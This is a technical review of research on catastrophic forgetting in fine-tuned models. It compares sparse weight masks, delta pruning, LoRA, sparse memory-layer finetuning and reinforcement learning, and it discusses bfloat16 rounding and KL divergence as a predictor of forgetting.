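Picking the weights with the largest new-task gradients speeds up learning but often increases forgetting. On CLIP, gradient selection gained 3.6 points more than random selection on the new tasks and lost 0.9 points more on ImageNet. On OLMo, a method that keeps the larger half of the gradient entries at each step lost 27.7% of the English assistant scores, which is closer to full fine-tuning than to the random mask. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, ResNet101 forgot 83.0 points of CIFAR-10 with MicroAdam, an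 optimizer that updates the entries with the largest gradients, compared with 68.1 with AdamW. With MicroAdam, it also reached only 14.9% on the flowers. These last two methods choose weights again at every step, so their updates could be dense by the end of training.

Masks worked much better when they were chosen using a small sample of old data, as the theory would suggest. With Yamaguchi and colleagues' method for scoring columns, OLMo's assistant scores fell by 5.9% instead of 18.2%, at the same density and with slightly better learning. The exact scoring method mattered little. In the Igbo experiment, losses on English-only tasks were 4.0% with their usual method, 4.3% with one borrowed from model compression, and 3.5% with Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The loss was 13.5% with a random choice. Replacing the original instruction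 data with Alpaca, a public dataset, also had little effect.

### Density and the shape of the mask

Zhang and colleagues varied how many weights their gradient rule selected in CLIP's first feed-forward layers. At 1%, 10% and 50%, the new-task gains were 17.7, 21.3 and 21.7 points, and the ImageNet losses were 1.11, 0.94 and 0.95 points. Selecting fifty times as many weights therefore barely changed the loss of pretrained ability. But forgetting of the groups of classes learned earlier in the sequence rose from 3.1 to 4.5 and then 7.8 points, so the researchers chose 10%.

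In the same experiments, the 1% gradient mask and the 10% random mask learned almost equally well, gaining 17.70 and 17.73 points. The 1% mask lost 1.11 points on ImageNet, while the 10% mask lost 0.04. The difference of about one point is small, but it goes against the idea that changing fewer weights is automatically safer.

On OLMo, density had a clearer effect. As Yamaguchi and colleagues increased the frozen share from 0% to 87.5%, the model generally kept more of its English abilities and learned less Igbo. The shape of the mask also mattered. They used the same scores to choose which weights to freeze, but froze either whole columns, whole rows or individual entries. After training on Igbo, the instruction-following score fell from 67.5 to 67.0 with frozen columns, 54.8 with frozen rows and 45.7 with frozen entries. Translation into Igbo was similar, at 37.1, 36.9 and 38.3 respectively.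 Freezing individual entries gave little protection, since its instruction-following score was about the same as full fine-tuning's average over the five languages.

Their explanation is that freezing a column leaves one of the layer's outputs unchanged. But in their notation, a column holds the weights applied to one input. Freezing it preserves what that input contributes to every output, but every output can still change through the other inputs. Keeping an output unchanged would require freezing a row. The experimental result may well be right, but it needs another explanation. Perhaps changing a weight does more harm when its input is strong. Column masks freeze all the weights on the strongest inputs, while a mask on individual entries lets the smaller weights on those inputs change. This doesn't explain why freezing individual entries also did worse than freezing random columns (45.7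 against 56.4).

Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, compare sparse and dense updates within CobwebNN, a small network that sorts images down a tree of concepts. Dense training adjusts every node in proportion to how well the image fits there, while sparse training adjusts only the nodes along one sampled path. Barari and colleagues conclude that sparse updates help reduce interference. However, the path depends on the image, so sparse training can still change much of the network over a whole dataset. The tests also use small image sets, such as handwritten digits. The results are therefore limited evidence about a fixed mask in a large pretrained model.

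### Pruning a finished delta

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on eight tasks, including reading comprehension and medical questions, then discarded most of the weight changes from each run. They tested old abilities with exam questions in English and Chinese, and with mathematics and programming problems.

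The obvious rule is to keep the largest entries of the delta. Removing up to 90% of the entries this way barely affected the new task, but at 85% the forgetting was still severe. Beyond 90%, old abilities recovered and the new skill faded. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changes that are large relative to the old weight:

score = |delta| − a × |delta| / |old weight|

Here a is the mean absolute value of the matrix's old weights. The rule keeps the entries with the highest scores. Under this rule, forgetting was much milder at 85%, and the main experiments remove 90%.

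The next table shows their average Llama-3-8B results over the eight tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Interpolation" moves every weight part of the way back to its old value, so it shrinks the delta but keeps it dense. The activation rule keeps changes to weights that are large and have strong inputs.

| Update | Entries changed | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 0.660 | 0.613 |
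| Full fine-tuning | nearly all | 0.816 | 0.216 |
| Interpolation | nearly all | 0.813 | 0.442 |
| Pruned by size | 10% | 0.817 | 0.423 |
| Pruned by the activation rule | 10% | 0.783 | 0.601 |
| Pruned by the forgetting-aware rule | 10% | 0.815 | 0.612 |
| LoRA | nearly all | 0.804 | 0.603 |

The comparison is useful because learning is nearly equal in most rows. Resetting 90% of the weights, chosen by size, preserved no more of the old abilities than shrinking the whole delta did. Resetting the same share with the forgetting-aware rule restored almost all of them. The rule also helped in training on two tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the first task, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.890 to 0.652 without pruning, but only to 0.878 with pruning.

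The size-pruning results need some caution because the paper's tables disagree. After training on WikiQA, a question-answering set, the old-ability score at 90% pruning is 0.129 in one table and 0.621 in another. A second task has a smaller discrepancy. Using the higher figures for both tasks would raise the size-pruning average to 0.49, still well short of 0.61. Full fine-tuning was also a very poor baseline. On several tasks it left the model scoring no better than chance on exam questions and unable to solve any programming problem. This may be because a model trained only on short answers stopped giving any other kind.

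### Do large weights hold the old knowledge?

Zhou and colleagues use a toy example to support their view that fine-tuning should leave large weights unchanged. A "teacher" network of two neurons defines the old task, and a larger "student" network learns to imitate it. The new task is the same teacher with one neuron added. They prove that training only the student's smallest neuron (among those whose output has the right sign) in very small steps turns it into a copy of the added neuron. In a simulation where they instead updated the weights with the largest gradients, the old neurons drifted from their earlier values and the student failed to learn the new one.

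The example favors freezing the large neurons by design, because the new task requires every old neuron unchanged and the student has one spare neuron. A real task may require existing features to change.

Experiments on language models point the other way. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried freezing the columns with the largest weights, without looking at their inputs. OLMo then lost 23.0% of its assistant scores, more than the 18.2% with random columns. The larger model showed the same ordering. The forgetting-aware rule is an even clearer counterexample, because its score can be rewritten as

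score = |delta| × (1 − a / |old weight|)

The score is negative when the old weight is smaller than average. With an average of 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0005 on a weight of 0.04 and −0.001 on a weight of 0.01. If only a tenth of the changes are kept, nearly all of them are on weights larger than average, so Huang and colleagues changed almost only large weights. NanoAdam changes only small ones, yet both papers report little forgetting. Both results could be right because the models and procedures differ, but size alone is evidently a poor guide to which weights are safe to change.

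### LoRA as the usual comparison

LoRA has been the standard baseline for low forgetting since the 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, although later work with other learning rates questioned its advantage. In most of the more recent comparisons with masks, LoRA forgets far less than full fine-tuning but does slightly worse than the best mask.

On Llama-3-8B, LoRA came close to the forgetting-aware rule on both measures. On reading comprehension, it learned as much as full fine-tuning (0.648 against 0.646) and scored 0.595 on old abilities, against 0.156 for full fine-tuning. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA at rank 128 scored 63.1 on MMLU and 71.6 on ARC-Challenge, between full fine-tuning and P2D. For CLIP, Zhang and colleagues combined LoRA with rehearsal and a penalty on changing important weights. This combination gained 15.1 points and lost 1.5, but even the random mask gained more and lost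 less. These results all come from papers that propose a rival method, and none of the papers compares full trade-off curves.

LoRA's low forgetting can be misleading when the model has also learned little. In the OLMo experiment, AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, lost only 9.0% of the assistant scores. But it learned almost nothing except to write better summaries. Its translation score fell from 20.1 to 19.9, and its reading comprehension in the new languages fell from 33.4% to 31.8%.

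The LoRA results also show that a dense update can cause little forgetting. Huang and colleagues used their rule to prune LoRA's merged delta. Removing 90% of it destroyed most of the new skill, but removing 3% was enough to undo the forgetting. For Llama trained on reading comprehension, removing 3% raised the old-ability score from 0.595 to its original 0.620 and lowered the new-task score only from 0.648 to 0.644. The formula implies that the discarded entries are mostly changes to weights that were close to zero. Removing a random 3% would help test whether the choice of entries explains the recovery. The pruned LoRA update still changed about 97% of the weights and left old abilities intact, while keeping only the largest 10% of the fully fine-tuned delta on the same task gave an old-ability score of 0.332.

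## What happens when new facts are written into a few memory slots?

A memory layer uses only a tiny share of its weights for each token, and which weights it uses changes from token to token. If a new fact is stored in weights the model rarely uses for other text, its behaviour on that text should hardly change. A mask on ordinary weights limits how many change, but the model generally still uses the changed weights on every input.

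### How a memory layer works

A memory layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer in a transformer. It holds a large table of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers learned in pretraining. For every token, the layer does the following:

1. It computes a query, another list of numbers, from the model's current representation of the token.
2. It scores each key by multiplying it with the query entry by entry and adding up the results, and it keeps the k slots with the highest scores.
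3. It turns those k scores into positive shares that sum to 1, using a function called softmax, and outputs the sum of the k values, each multiplied by its share.

Suppose four slots have scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The layer keeps slots 1 and 3, and softmax gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 times the first value plus 0.27 times the third. The values in slots 2 and 4 have no effect on this token.

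Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoided this by building every key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give about a million combinations, but the layer compares each half of the query with only 1,024 half-keys. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, extended the design to 128 billion memory weights and added a gate that rescales the output depending on the input. They hoped that sparse updates to such layers would reduce forgetting, but left this to later work.

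If fine-tuning changes only the values in the memory slots, the model's output stays exactly the same on any text for which it reads none of the changed slots. But the model reads certain slots for almost every text, so the protection against forgetting depends on which slots change.

### Choosing which slots to train

Lin and colleagues call their method sparse memory finetuning. At each training step, they count how often the current batch of examples reads each slot. The most-read slots are not necessarily the best ones to change, because some of them do general work such as predicting syntax. So the researchers borrow TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words common in one document and rare in others:

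score = (reads of this slot / all reads in the batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of background batches, which is 1,000 batches of general text like that used in pretraining, and n is how many of them read the slot at least once. Only the values of the t highest-scoring slots receive a gradient, and these slots are selected again for each batch. The keys, the other values and the rest of the model stay frozen.

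For example, suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads in total, and three of the slots it reads have these counts:

| Slot | Reads in the batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 999 of 1,000 | 0.00002 |
| B | 50 | 9 of 1,000 | 0.0230 |
| C | 100 | 499 of 1,000 | 0.0069 |

If t is 2 and these are the only candidates, the method trains B and C. Ranking by reads alone would pick A and C, and a change to A could affect nearly any text.

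### Learning facts and documents

Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers, and replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 with a memory of 1 million slots. Each slot's value holds 1,024 numbers. Four heads search the memory separately and read 32 slots each, for a total of up to 128 slots per token. They compared sparse memory finetuning of this model with full fine-tuning and LoRA on an ordinary model pretrained on the same data.

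In the first experiment, the models learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one after another. The researchers rephrased each question and answer as a statement and filled a batch of 64 with paraphrases of it. For the memory model, t was 500. The researchers scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The ordinary model seems to have started at about 0.36, so not all the facts were new to the models. All three methods ended above 0.7.

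F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The three methods learned roughly the same amount, which makes this comparison stronger than many. Lin and colleagues also ran each method with a range of settings and plotted how much it learned against its accuracy on HellaSwag. Sparse memory finetuning again had the best trade-off between the two.

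Their second experiment used documents instead of single facts. They took 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and split the Wikipedia pages behind them into 1,824 passages. At each step, they trained on many synthetic rewritings of one passage. They raised t to 10,000 because a passage contains more information than a single fact. At their best settings, full fine-tuning and LoRA learned the documents as well as the memory model did, but they forgot more on the held-out tests.

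Both baselines learned much better from documents than from single facts, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the more varied training text. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), a study without memory layers, suggests that varied text can also greatly reduce forgetting. The researchers taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when cooled. They trained a LoRA on each fact and merged it into the model before moving on to the next. When they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

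In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. Accuracy on the first fact fell to 8–9% when the later facts came as repeated statements, but was 44–48% when they came with varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made little difference. So a dense update can cause much less forgetting if the training data are less repetitive. Lin and colleagues used paraphrases with every method, so variety doesn't explain the gap between their methods, but richer examples might narrow it.

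### Which slots change matters more than how many are read

A memory layer alone does not prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch read, the model learned about as much as when they trained only the top 500 slots, but it forgot more. They estimate that a batch reads between 1,000 and 100,000 slots, so this variant probably updated many more slots.

Comparing TF-IDF with raw read counts shows the effect of which slots are chosen, separately from how many. With 500 slots, the model learned about as well using raw counts as using TF-IDF, but forgot more. With 50 slots, the gap between the two methods widened on both the new facts and the old tests. This agrees with the results for masks on ordinary weights, where using a sample of old data to choose which weights to freeze reduced forgetting at the same density.

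The choice of background text had a similar effect. With the TriviaQA facts themselves as background, the model forgot significantly more and learned slightly less. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as general text. The method therefore needs a reasonable sample of what the model should keep, but the sample doesn't have to come from the exact test domain.

Lin and colleagues also examined why so few slots can be enough. For each fact, they identified the slots that the model read both when processing every paraphrase of the fact and when answering the question about it. This core set usually had 100 to 500 slots. For a question about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, it had 477, but training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. For a question about the first US-born winner of golf's British Open, the core set had 193 slots, and the model needed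 100 trained slots. The slots selected by TF-IDF tended to overlap with the core set, often at the start or end of names, even though the selection didn't use the question.

### The optimizer and the starting model

The 11% figure comes from a comparison in which Lin and colleagues trained the memory model with the optimizer SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent, without rescaling) and the baselines with AdamW.

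The choice between SGD and AdamW matters for a sparse update. SGD leaves a slot unchanged when its gradient is zero. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so a slot selected at one step may keep changing at the next, even if it isn't selected again. It also shrinks weights regardless of their gradient, so unselected slots may change too, unless the code prevents it.

The researchers first used AdamW for all three methods. Sparse memory finetuning learned about as much as the other two and forgot less, so the optimizer doesn't account for its whole advantage. Switching the memory model to SGD reduced its forgetting further. The 11% therefore includes some benefit from the optimizer, and the gap was probably smaller when all three methods used AdamW.

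They also tried SGD on the baselines:

| Training of the ordinary model with SGD | F1 on the 1,000 facts | NaturalQuestions F1 | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too small to change the scores | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, best learning | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

SGD made the baselines forget less but also learn less, and none reached the 0.7 that all three methods achieved in the main comparison. With SGD, the memory model passed 0.7 while keeping its loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, below 1.5 (higher is worse).

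The memory model also began with better scores, so the 11% and the 89% are shares of different totals. Berges and colleagues found a similar advantage in their models with a 1.3-billion-weight base. A basic memory layer raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 7.8% to 9.8% and F1 on TriviaQA from 32.6 to 39.5, but it also brought the total number of weights to 3.4 billion.

A stronger starting point could make a model more robust, but another result suggests that it isn't enough. The memory model forgot severely when Lin and colleagues fully fine-tuned it. Its GSM8K loss rose to 3.87, a perplexity of about 48, compared with a perplexity below 5 after sparse memory finetuning. However, this result comes from a single learning rate, and the two runs may also have used different optimizers.

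### Sparse at each step, less sparse over a run

Each step trains 500 of the million slots, or 0.05% of the pool, but the selection is new every time, so a run of 1,000 steps makes 500,000 selections. That would change half the pool if no slot were selected twice, or an expected 39% or so if each step picked slots at random. Half the pool holds 512 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's weights. In the document experiment, 1,824 steps of 10,000 slots make about 18 million selections, an average of about 18 per slot.

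These are upper limits or illustrations, since related facts probably share slots. Lin and colleagues report the number of trainable weights per batch, which describes the density of one step. The final delta could be hundreds of times denser.

The low forgetting may make sense even if many slots changed. The background counts stay the same throughout the run, so a slot that the model reads for almost all general text scores close to zero at every step. The method can therefore change a large part of the pool over time while mostly avoiding the slots that old abilities use most.

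Protecting general abilities does not necessarily protect facts learned earlier in the same run. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, tested this on a large language model with a different kind of memory, a table with rows for short sequences of tokens. A fixed rule determines which rows the model reads for a given text. Wu trained the model on seven tasks in turn, changing only the rows that each task used, and compared this with training one set of LoRA matrices on all seven tasks and with merging a new set into the model after each task.

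Wu measured drift, the size of the change in the model's internal representations relative to their original size. After seven tasks, drift on general mathematics text was 26% with memory training, 64% with merged LoRA and 97% with shared LoRA. With memory training, drift was already 25% after the first task and then stayed flat, because later changes partly cancelled earlier ones. The model lost none of the general programming problems it could solve before.

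The memory did worse on the seven learned tasks. It learned difficult tasks less well than LoRA, and its loss on earlier tasks rose as much as shared LoRA's. Merged LoRA retained those tasks best. Tasks that used the same rows overwrote each other's changes, while general text rarely used those rows. Wu trained all the rows a task used, without a TF-IDF filter, so a more selective method might have reduced the overwriting. Lin and colleagues' model scored well on 1,000 facts after learning them in sequence, but those were separate facts from one dataset, and different tasks may use the same rows more often.

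### Re-implementations on a smaller model

Lin and colleagues' method needs a model with a memory layer, which most pretrained models don't have. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an already trained chat model with about half a billion weights. They trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement, then fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA or SimpleQA.

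Sparse training learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning learned less in the same few hundred steps and raised the loss on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning may have done worse on both measures because its settings were unsuitable. Goyal and colleagues also tried replacing TF-IDF with a selection rule based on KL divergence, which favours slots that account for a much larger share of reads in the current batch than in background text. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better on TriviaQA, while the KL rule made training more stable on SimpleQA.

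The same team then ran the more careful comparison reported by Gupta and colleagues, with several random seeds and AdamW for every method. The new task was MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. They either replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers or added memory layers alongside them, which made the model about 10% larger.

| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
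|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Replaced layers, KL rule | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Added memory, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory and trained scale, KL rule | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With added memory and the KL rule, the model gained 2.5 points on MedMCQA. It lost only 0.4 points on TriviaQA, and its perplexity improved slightly. LoRA gained 4.6 points and full fine-tuning 5.4, but both damaged the old abilities much more. The original selection rule, TF-IDF, did not reproduce the learning in this setting. With that rule and added memory, the model gained only 0.2 points, so there was little learning that could have caused forgetting.

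Replacing the layers lowered the old scores sharply even though the medical training was sparse, and much of that damage may have come from discarding the original layers. The slight improvement in perplexity with added memory may come from the earlier training on conversations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of that earlier training. Scores taken just before the medical training would have helped to separate them. The medical training was also sparse only at each step. By their reported settings, it took 11,250 steps and selected 512 of the 16,384 slots in each layer per step, enough to choose every slot about 350 times.

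The comparison is hard to interpret mainly because the methods learned different amounts. If LoRA's TriviaQA score had fallen in proportion to its gain on MedMCQA, it would have dropped about 3.4 points by the time LoRA had gained 2.5. But most of the drop could have come during LoRA's last two points of gain. If so, a shorter run or a smaller learning rate might have matched the memory model.

The version with a trained scale gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It adds three trainable numbers, each controlling how strongly one memory layer affects the output. With the KL rule, the gain rose from 2.5 to 3.4 points, but the loss on TriviaQA rose from 0.4 to 3.3. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Because the three numbers affect every input, they could cause widespread forgetting even though they add almost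 nothing to the density of the update. These results show that sparse memory finetuning can teach this model a little with little forgetting. Showing that it beats LoRA would require LoRA runs that stop at a gain of 2.5 points, or memory runs that reach 4.6.

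## Does reinforcement learning forget less because it changes fewer weights?

Reinforcement learning probably doesn't forget less because it changes fewer weights. It tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning and to leave more weights unchanged. But much of that sparsity comes from rounding, and forgetting seems to depend more on how much the model's outputs change than on how many weights change.

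In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither method normally uses a mask, so every weight can change.

### Most weights look untouched

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven algorithms and ten models, only about 5–30% of the weights had changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning had changed 85–94%. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large model that went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights. (The researchers count DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning, although these usually learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.)

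The changes affected a similar proportion of the weights in almost every matrix. They also had nearly full rank, at 99.2–99.8% of the maximum in four models. A LoRA update, by contrast, is dense but low in rank.

The weights changed by different training runs partly overlap. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other. Chance would give 36.7%, the share of all weights that the other run changed. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO had changed, against 23.0% expected by chance. Even with the same data and algorithm, about 40% of the weights changed in one run did not change in the other, so the skill evidently doesn't depend on one particular set of weights.

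The researchers then tested whether the other weights mattered. They noted which weights a full run had changed, went back to the starting model, and trained it again with all the other weights frozen. With DPO, average accuracy was 41.9% for this restricted run and 40.3% for the full one. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a mathematics test and the full one scored 69.8%. Freezing the other weights therefore did not harm the new skill, but the researchers needed a full run first to find out which weights to freeze.

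Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude that the restricted run produces nearly the same model, weight for weight, but this is less convincing. For DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched, but that includes the frozen weights, which had to match. If those made up 81% of the model, as in the published DPO model, the two runs agreed on only about two-thirds of the rest. All the weights matched within 0.0001, but at these runs' learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight would need roughly 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

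Sparse updates also occurred outside reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69.4% in another. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Mukherjee and colleagues therefore think the main cause of sparse updates is training data close to what the model would already write. However, some of their comparisons use published models whose training settings may have differed in other ways, including the learning rate.

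They also suggest that changing fewer weights may explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities, but they did not measure forgetting.

### How rounding hides small changes

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own experiments to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

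A bfloat16 number has seven bits for its fractional part, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. The computer rounds anything in between to the nearest available value.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a change must exceed about 1/256 of a weight to register after rounding, or roughly 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. The learning rate in the paper was 0.000003, and the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less at each step, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction. The exact number depends on where the weight lies between two rounding boundaries, and about 20 steps are enough from the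 midpoint. A single step can change weights smaller than about 0.0008, but most weights in a language model are much larger.

If the weights are stored only in bfloat16, rounding discards any change too small to move a weight to its next value. In the more common setup, the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Small changes then accumulate in the copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weight.

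Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how visible the same updates are in different formats. They trained a model with 30 billion weights using GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Number format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit (float16) | 2.43% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

Float16 is also a 16-bit format, but it has ten fractional bits instead of seven, so it registers smaller changes. In all five training setups the team tried, 0.60–0.70% of the weights changed in bfloat16 and more than 99.4% changed in 32-bit.

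Miahi and Belilovsky found much the same in five smaller models. About 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% did not change in bfloat16. This makes it unlikely that most weights in ordinary reinforcement learning receive no updates. Many of the weights that Mukherjee and colleagues classed as never updated may have received updates too small to detect.

Over a whole run, the share of weights changed grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update in Hu and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of the weights that changed had changed before.

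The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold for a change. Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.00001, which can hide even changes that bfloat16 registers. At that threshold, 96.0% of the weights in one model trained with the KTO algorithm counted as unchanged, compared with 71.8% at a threshold of 0.00000001. For a model trained with PPO, another common algorithm, the share fell from 80.8% to 52.5%.

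### Does the pretrained model steer the updates?

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed threshold with a test of whether the stored bfloat16 value had changed. They still found that 36–92% of the weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% in supervised fine-tuning. In two models that started from the same 14-billion-weight base and reached similar mathematics scores, reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8%.

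This doesn't contradict the 32-bit result, because the new count is still of 16-bit weights. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding alone cannot keep a weight fixed for thousands of steps if a 32-bit copy is accumulating every change. They propose that each step of reinforcement learning can alter the model's outputs only slightly, and that the structure of the pretrained weights then makes some weights more likely to change than others.

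Many weights could also stay in place because random updates partly cancel out. At the learning rate of 0.000001 that Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiments, 3,000 steps in random directions would typically move a weight only about √3,000 ≈ 55 steps from its start. That distance, 0.000055, is slightly too small to change the stored value of a typical weight of 0.02.

Still, the visible changes have a pattern. The researchers compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In one block of the model, this ratio averaged 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows and columns of the matrices.

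Reinforcement learning changed fewer of what the paper calls principal weights than chance would predict. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices ordered from strongest to weakest, and the strongest ones define its principal directions. Principal weights are the entries that are largest when only those strongest matrices are added up. Reinforcement learning also barely rotated the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more.

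Part of this pattern could come from rounding, because a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. If every run took small steps everywhere, small weights would show changes most often, and runs that start from the same model have the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues did find that visible changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. The difference in rotation is harder to explain by rounding, but it could come from the size of the updates. The paper's bound on how far the principal directions can rotate is lower for smaller updates, and the comparison doesn't hold update size fixed.

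In one of two more direct tests of the cause, researchers rotated the weights in two attention layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between the weights changed in this run and in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the locations of the changes depend on the pretrained values. However, the rotation also changed which individual weights were small, so the rounding explanation predicts a similar result.

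In the other intervention, the researchers trained models under fixed masks. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training only weights that were small or non-principal, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training and reached similar accuracy. The choice of weights therefore affects how well reinforcement learning works. The researchers didn't measure old abilities in either intervention, so the results don't show that avoiding principal weights reduces forgetting.

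### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in a 3-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and in a robot-control model trained to pick up a can. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on old tasks hardly changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only by losing old abilities. The two methods used largely overlapping ranges of learning rates on the language tasks, so a smaller learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference in forgetting.

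They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL = sum over possible outputs of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for an output and q is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The KL divergence is 0.02 if fine-tuning shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 if it shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. Measuring the divergence requires no data from old tasks.

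Because reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, most of the evidence comes from a toy task. A small network first learned to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a 4. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

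In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In another, the label was picked at random, from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit. Varying the learning rate, schedule and stopping point gave about 500 results per method.

The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

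| Predictor in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with p and q swapped | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Total absolute weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

All the results lay close to one curve of forgetting against KL divergence, whichever method or labels had produced them. In the toy task, KL divergence had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 for weight change. In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. The weight-change figure comes only from the toy task and measures the total distance that the weights moved, not how many of them moved. The paper gives no R² for sparsity.

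### Changing the labels

To go beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the labels that would make the network fully accurate with the smallest possible KL divergence. These "oracle" labels keep the correct answers in the same proportions as in the original network's output. For example, if the original network sees a picture of a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.3 to label 4, 0.2 to label 8, 0.1 to label 0, and 0.4 to the odd labels together, the oracle labels are 4, 8 and 0 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Always using 0 is equally accurate but requires a much larger change in the outputs.

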